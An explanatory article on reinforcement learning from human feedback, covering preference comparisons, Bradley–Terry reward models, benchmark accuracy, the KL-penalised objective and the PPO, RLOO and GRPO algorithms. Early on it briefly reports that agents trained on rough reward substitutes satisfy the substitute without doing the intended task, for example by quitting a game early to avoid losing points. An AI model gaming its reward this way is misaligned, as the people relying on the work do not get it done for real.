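# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its Nash, Stackelberg and safe variants

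## Learning from human comparisons, and the terms used here

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually people compare two outputs and pick the better one. A separate network learns to predict those picks by giving each output a score, and further training then makes the system more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Developers apply RLHF mostly to language models, the systems behind chat assistants, after those models have learned to predict text from the web. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts RLHF as part of post-training, which is all the training that follows that first large stage.

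### Why people compare

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and training tries to raise the score. An Atari game comes with one, the points on the screen, but most tasks do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward function would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how. A rough substitute is easy to write, but training tends to find behaviour that satisfies the substitute without doing what was intended. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that left its game early to avoid losing points.

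Nobody has a formula for a good written answer. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and critics have found that it tracks human judgement poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that training a model only to imitate human text does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym from the one the human writer used.

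Demonstrations are another way to train a system without a formula for the reward, and RLHF uses them in its first stage. But they require someone who can do the task well, and a system that imitates will struggle to surpass the person it copies. Almost anybody can watch a one-legged simulated robot attempt a backflip twice and say which attempt came closer, even though nobody can demonstrate a backflip in that body.

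People could also score each output. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, both report that people found it hard to score outputs consistently and easier to compare them, though this is the researchers' experience and not a measured result. In a related test, Christiano and colleagues used a program that knew the true reward to supply either exact reward totals or comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size of the totals varied so much, but neither kind of data was consistently better on the Atari games. Because the program made no mistakes, the test shows how easily a network fits each kind of data, not how consistently people can provide it.

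A drawback of comparisons is that they record which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. If one labeler (a person, usually a contractor, who compares answers) finds one answer slightly smoother and another labeler finds the other answer dangerous, their judgments count equally.

### Terms

A *prompt*, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a *response*, y, is the text the model returns. The model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response, so the model is a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it responds to x with y.

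*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on prompts paired with responses that people wrote. A fixed copy of the resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref, and later training must keep the model close to it.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Papers often write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. The pairs reflect an underlying *preference function*, p(y ≻ y'|x), which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y' given the prompt x. If 70 people in 100 prefer y, then p(y ≻ y'|x) = 0.7 and p(y' ≻ y|x) = 0.3.

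Values well below 1 are normal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would correspond to a preference function of about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The "randomly chosen person" is also an idealisation. The labelers were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to broader human values.

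*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy and its reference policy on a prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

that is, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the responses that the policy itself gives. Suppose that only two responses, A and B, are possible and that the reference policy gives each half the time. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be 0 if the policy had not moved. If the reference policy had given A only one time in a hundred, the same final policy would stand at 0.9 · ln(90) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82, about ten times as far away. So the measure comes down hardest on responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

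RLHF and its variants generally subtract this divergence, multiplied by a weight τ (β in the OpenAI papers), from whatever else they maximise. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations 24 tokens long, they steered the divergence to 10, which means that on average the trained policy made each token it chose about 1.5 times as likely as the original model did.

### The three stages

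First, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune a pretrained model on them. Next, the fine-tuned model produces several responses to each of many prompts, and labelers pick the better ones. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives a score to a single response, so that its scores predict the labelers' picks. Last, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. This last stage needs no people, which makes the method practical because reinforcement learning needs far more examples than people could judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the method reduces human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. Developers can also repeat the last two stages by having labelers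 compare the new policy's responses and refitting the reward model before optimising further.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues, which independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. The term RLHF appeared about a decade later, with work on language models.

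Early systems handled small problems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Their raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per choice on average. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 choices brought the system close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the system did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own points, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert it never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also tried tasks with no ready formula for the reward. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land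 upright and repeat. The researchers made those comparisons themselves. Their human-feedback results on the standard tasks come from single training runs, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

Ziegler and colleagues extended learning from human comparisons to pretrained language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training the model to write in a given style took little data. After 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description.

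For summaries, however, the model copied whole sentences after 60,000 labels, 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to the posters' own by 96% to 4%, and they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is quick to check for.

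A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and supervised the labelers much more closely, training them, giving them regular feedback and checking their judgements against the researchers' own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). They collected nearly 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size with only supervised fine-tuning. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, the preference for their summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 points, but those of a 6.7-billion-parameter model were still preferred about 65% of the time.

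Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to many kinds of instructions, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, with the same methods but slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Three questions that the variants answer differently

In these papers, RLHF involves three decisions that are easy to confuse: what to learn from the comparisons, which policy to call best given what was learned, and whether one judgement should cover every criterion.

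RLHF learns a score for each response. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The alternative is a *preference model*, a network that takes both responses as input and estimates the preference function directly. Scores always put responses in a single order, whereas a preference model can also represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

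Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to win a comparison, as Munos and colleagues note. Suppose a steady policy always gives responses with a score of 0, while an erratic policy gives a response with a score of 20 one time in ten and a response with a score of −1 otherwise. The erratic policy has the higher average, 1.1, but people would prefer its response only about 34% of the time, because a response with a very high score still wins only one comparison.

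Their own method, *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), judges a policy by whether its answers are preferred to a rival's, and looks for a policy that no rival beats on average. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) presents a method, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, that trains two players who move in turn. The Leader answers first, then the Follower sees that answer and tries to give one that is preferred to it. Both methods use the preference function and do not fit scores.

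When labelers give a single verdict on two responses, they must trade one criterion against another, and how they do so depends on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same two responses could get opposite labels. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) have labelers rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. The researchers fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is, to the harmlessness data. They then maximise reward under a limit on cost.

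In the research papers, SLHF stands for *Stackelberg learning from human feedback*, not the safe variant, which is called *Safe RLHF*. Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), also uses the name Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF keeps the Bradley–Terry scores of plain RLHF but splits the single judgement in two. SLHF, like NLHF, drops the scores and keeps the single judgement.

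## The reward model, which turns comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, on which RLHF and Safe RLHF both rely, comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. With r(x,y) for the score of a response, the formula is

p(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Inverting the formula converts a winning probability p into a gap of ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. If people prefer a response 8 times in 10, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39.

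### From comparisons to a training loss

Nobody observes the scores. Developers have only preference pairs, so they look for the scores under which the recorded picks would have been most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the picks are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Training therefore minimises the average of

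−ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) = ln(1 + e^(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w))),

which is the loss that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use for their own reward models.

When two responses have equal scores, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The size of the slope equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.12 when the preferred response is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2. The pairs that the model gets wrong therefore change it the most.

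For the response that won 8 comparisons in 10, the total loss at a gap d is −8 ln σ(d) − 2 ln(1 − σ(d)). This is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives the gap of 1.39 again. The average loss per comparison is still 0.50 there, because no gap can fit both the eight wins and the two losses perfectly. If all ten people had agreed, there would be no best gap, because the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The same is true of any pair with a single label. In practice, the gaps stay finite because one network has to score every pair and training stops early. Malik and colleagues describe a single pass over the data as the usual precaution, although eight of their own eighteen best reward models were trained for two passes.

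### What the formula assumes

Because the model's predictions depend only on score differences, the log-odds add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. This holds even if people comparing A with C directly prefer A at a different rate.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) examines the same formula in chess, where Elo ratings use it to predict results from rating differences. Its example has three players and no cycle: player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and player 2 almost always beats player 3. If those win rates are set at 55% and 95%, and each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting scores rank player 2 first. They predict that player 2 beats player 1 about 61% of the time, although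 player 2 loses 55% of those games. Player 2's many wins over player 3 raise its score, which also raises its predicted chance against player 1. In the same way, a response that thoroughly beats one bad rival could score higher than a response that people slightly prefer to it.

Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player a second number, which measures how consistently that player beats weaker opponents. Adding this number improved predictions of unseen results across a wide range of games. The evidence comes only from games, but there are good reasons to expect written answers to break the rule too.

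One reason the model can fail is that labelers differ. It uses a single scale for the whole population, and pooled comparisons may not fit that scale even if each labeler's own comparisons fit the model. Suppose that half the labelers cannot tell A, B and C apart and pick at random, while the other half rank A above B above C, with a score gap of 3 at each step. Pooled together, they prefer A to B 73% of the time, the average of 50% and 95%, and likewise B to C. But they prefer A to C only 75% of the time, because the first half still pick at random and the second half can only rise from 95% to nearly 100%. The model, fitted to the first two comparisons, predicts 88% for A over C.

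The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail when a labeler's errors on two responses are correlated. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the standard derivation, in which a labeler perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Now take two copies of one answer, the second with a typo corrected. A labeler who overrates the first copy overrates the second for the same reasons, so the errors mostly cancel and the corrected copy might win 95% of the time, which the model treats as a score gap of about 3. If the corrected copy ties with some third answer, the model must then predict that the copy with the typo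 beats that answer only 5% of the time, which is far too low for a difference of one typo.

The loss also treats the labels as independent, though they often are not. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together.

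Finally, the reward model gives a response the same score regardless of which response it is compared with. Yet a labeler may notice a missing warning only because the other response contains one. Dong and colleagues state the general test for whether such scores can fit the comparisons. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. For the mixed labelers above, they sum to about 0.86. The test always fails when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three log-odds are then positive, so no scores can reproduce all three.

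### What a score does not measure

Scores have no absolute zero. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between them, and so doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The cost model in Safe RLHF, however, needs a meaningful zero, which requires additional labels.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. A poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a tax answer with a score of 1. The same weights produce both scores, so the scores will be related in some way, but nothing in the loss makes that relation correct. Learning the correct relation would require comparisons across prompts or ratings on a common scale.

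Under the random-error interpretation, the gap between two scores is the difference in perceived quality relative to the size of the errors. It doesn't measure how much people care, so a trivial difference that is easy to notice gets a larger gap than a serious fault that is hard to spot. Suppose 90% of labelers choose "red" over "green" when the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow. The gap is ln 9, about 2.2, though nobody minds either answer. If 60% reject an answer that gives a dangerous dose of a drug and 40% miss the error, the gap is only about 0.4.

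### Building the network and labelling the data

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small "head" that outputs one number. The body of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features, and the head turns the features into a score. Two responses with identical features must therefore get identical scores. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features improve the fit by distinguishing more responses, but also expose more comparisons that no single score can reconcile. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest with features of intermediate richness.

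The starting model matters a good deal. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama 3.1 reward models ten times their size.

Reward models' training data come from several sources. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a popular 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 80,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter one trained on more than 2.4 million, some labelled by people and some synthesised by AI. Malik and colleagues also list language models' judgements and automatic checks of correctness among the usual sources of labels. So the "human feedback" in the method's name can be a loose description of what the reward model learned from.

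A newer design, the generative reward model, is a language model that outputs its judgment as text. Some rate a single response, while others take two responses and pick the better one. The latter are preference models in the sense used here, and they need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

### How often people agree

Agreement among labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement rates were similar for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

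When labelers agree with each other 72.6% of the time, the best possible accuracy at predicting a single labeler's choice depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair splits people 84 to 16, always guessing the majority's choice matches a single labeler 84% of the time. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible guesser is right only about 73% of the time. The true limit lies somewhere between. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of labelers left out. If the pairs were of similar difficulty, that could be close to the limit.

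### Accuracy on benchmarks

Because reward modelling is a separate step, developers can test the reward model before using it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues count this among the advantages of the design. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test, with items covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and the reward model passes the item if it scores the chosen response higher.

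*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that top scores on that test are now around 95%, which leaves little room for improvement. Leaked questions also raised some early scores. The Skywork team later removed from its training set 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the test's prompts.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The designers chose items with a verifiable answer where they could, because labels that record only preferences are subjective. Scores can therefore exceed the limit that disagreement between people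 sets on how well a model can predict their choices.

Leading models scored 20 points or more lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. For instance, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.1% on the old benchmark for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 73.1% on the new one. Much of that drop may come from the format alone, because a model that wins each two-way comparison 93% of the time would pick the best of four about 80% of the time if its errors were independent.

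The best model in mid-2025 was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a given letter. It is a small network with a score head, yet it beat much larger general-purpose models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). A year later, the top score had hardly changed. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for its own 27-billion-parameter generative judge and the same 84.1% for the Skywork model.

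A reward model's average accuracy can hide a serious bias toward elaborate style. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles, and in its "hard" items the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the results of one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which got 88.9% of the easy items right, 71.9% of the normal ones and 42.1% of the hard ones. Random guessing would get 50%, so on hard items this model's score followed style more than correctness. Newer models do much better on the benchmark as a whole, and the best in *Skill-RM*'s comparison averages 92.8%.

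These benchmarks test whether a reward model recognises a right answer. *UXBench Pro* (2026) objects that they do not measure whether the reward model captures what different users prefer, which the Bradley–Terry model was meant to estimate.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use the model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, on tasks from school mathematics to coding. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The link looks weaker in a specialised domain. *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of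 0.63 on counselling dialogues, though it measured quality only by similarity to a reference counsellor's replies.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, provided they came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When these conditions were not met, results fell sharply, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

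Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.38 between generative judges' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the results of training with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a negative correlation for the top models on the first RewardBench.

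A more accurate reward model may not train a better policy, and Shang and colleagues show mathematically why for a simplified policy. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error has almost no effect on training if it concerns a response that the policy almost never gives. The same is usually true if the response scores below the policy's current average, because training is already making that response less likely.

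Some errors even help. Suppose the best response deserves 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy starts out far more likely to give the mediocre response than the best one. With correct scores, training makes the mediocre response more likely and then stalls there for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre response −1, training moves directly toward the best one. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, a corrected accuracy measure that doesn't penalize harmless errors usually predicted results better, though it too stayed below 0.4.

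Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Dividing every score by 100 leaves all rankings intact but makes the differences that drive training 100 times smaller. A benchmark also uses a fixed set of responses, but the policy's responses change as it trains. In a toy experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that was accurate at the start quickly became less accurate as the policy changed.

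In the most direct comparison, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons in writing before its verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Among the reasoning judges, a version saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished version, with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause of the weaker policies.

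This evidence is limited because some of it relies on learned models to judge policy quality. Raychev and colleagues used a third learned judge, which was itself a quick judge that answers at once. When they checked 80 pairs of stories with a different model, the policies trained by the quick judges won 42, too close to half to show which policies were better. Shang and colleagues also used a reward model as the ground truth, although they saw similar trends with a GPT model as judge. Malik and colleagues' benchmarks are less exposed to this problem because many of their tasks have checkable answers, and they also found that accuracy was a poor guide once reinforcement learning began. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from the policy's own model family and prompts, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

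## Raising the score while staying close to the starting model

In the last stage of RLHF, developers train the policy against the finished reward model. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over the training prompts and over the responses that the policy itself gives.

Without the second term, the best policy would always answer each prompt with its highest-scoring response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, advise against this because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and because the policy would lose its variety. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that text becomes less coherent when training drops the penalty. The weight τ is the smallest gain in average score that justifies one more unit of divergence from the reference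 policy. At τ = 0.5, that gain is half a point.

Some theoretical work sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) do this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* and show that the two approaches are equivalent.

### The exact solution

The objective has a solution that fits on one line. Take a single prompt, leave x out of the notation, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

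Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = τ · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ · ln Z.

Now put this expression into J. The two terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So J has exactly one maximum, at π = π*.

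Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the reference probabilities and scores below. At τ = 1, the weights π_ref · exp(r/τ) are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the optimal policy.

| Response | Reference policy | Score | Optimal policy, τ = 1 | Optimal policy, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
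| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The reference policy has an average score of 0.70 and a divergence of 0. Training raises these to 1.35 and 0.32 at τ = 1, and to 1.76 and 0.92 at τ = 0.5. Always giving C would raise the average score to 2, but the divergence would be ln 5, or about 1.61. At τ = 1, J would then be 0.39, which is lower than both the 0.70 without training and the optimum of 1.03.

RLHF therefore reweights the responses the starting model already gives. Between any two responses, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds by exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their scores, so halving τ squares the factor. C scores 2 points more than A, so at τ = 1 the odds of C against A go up by a factor of 7.4, from 0.4 to about 3. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, people also prefer C to A at odds of 7.4 to 1.

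The optimal policy never gives a response that the reference policy never gives, whatever its score, and a very rare response stays rare. Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in a million, and that response scores 5 points more than every other. At τ = 1, the optimal policy still gives it only about once in 6,700 tries.

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. The reward model's zero point can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without changing the optimum.

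### Learning from samples

Developers can't compute the optimal policy directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. They also can't backpropagate from the score through the text to the policy's weights, as in ordinary training, because picking a token is a discrete choice, so they have to train the policy using sampled responses.

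The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty for that response:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − τ · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Averaged over the policy's responses, R equals J. To raise the average, the program uses the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the weights. A small change in π(y|x) equals π(y|x) times the change in its logarithm, so the gradient of the average of R is the average of

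R(x,y) · ∇ ln π(y|x)

over the policy's own responses, where ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. (R itself also changes with the policy, but that part averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.) The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a few responses and takes a step along this estimate.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose we add 10 to the scores in the table, so that A, B and C score 10, 11 and 12. REINFORCE then pushes up every sampled response by almost the same amount, and the difference between a good and a bad response emerges only over many samples. Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average reward of 10.7, reduces this noise. The pushes become −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C, and the average direction does not change, again because the probabilities sum to 1. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*,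 and most of the algorithms below differ in how they estimate it.

At the optimal policy, R is the same for every response. With the original scores and τ = 1, R is 0 + 1.03 for A, 1 + 0.03 for B and 2 − 0.97 for C, which all equal 1.03. No response has an advantage over another, so the gradient is zero.

### PPO and its clipped update

OpenAI's early systems used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed for simulated robots and games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Collecting samples takes a lot of computation, so PPO makes several updates on each batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from an older version of the policy, π_old, and further updates on them can make the policy much worse.

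PPO treats each token as an action. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" forces ρ into the given range and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective up to 0.36, and after that there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.24. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a good token has fallen to 0.20, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and it still pushes the probability back up.

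Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the update on seven simulated robot tasks, running each version three times per task. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative, a KL penalty between successive policies, averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored very low on one task.

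Clipping limits how far the policy moves from π_old on one batch, but the program replaces π_old with every new batch, so the policy could stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up very far from where it began. The KL penalty in J limits the total distance from π_ref, which stays fixed.

PPO trains a *critic* to get an advantage for every token. The critic is a second network that predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. This prediction is hard to learn in RLHF because the reward model gives a score only at the last token. PPO also has to keep as many as four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

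### Simpler baselines: RLOO and GRPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF hardly needs PPO's safeguards. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so an early update is less likely to ruin it than to ruin a robot policy that starts from random behaviour. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it, if anything, helped slightly. Training also worked better the less it relied on the critic's intermediate predictions.

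They therefore treat the whole response as one action and drop the critic. Their preferred algorithm, *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. The first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67, and the second and third have advantages of −1.33 and 0. Each baseline excludes the response's own reward, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

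Ahmadian and colleagues tested the algorithms on Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters, using Reddit summaries and a public set of assistant dialogues. GPT-4 judged each trained model's output against a reference text from the dataset, and the table gives the percentage of these comparisons each method won. DPO, in the last row, learns from the preference data without a reward model.

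| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO's lead over PPO is large, but the PPO runs look weak. In the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, so the 32% may reflect very short answers or poor tuning more than the algorithm itself. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against people's. Still, plain REINFORCE is much simpler than PPO and did at least as well everywhere, which supports their main claim.

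*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, also compares responses to the same prompt. From each response's reward it subtracts the average for the whole group, including that response, which gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by (k − 1)/k. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question with τ = 0.04 and took a single step on each batch, so ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

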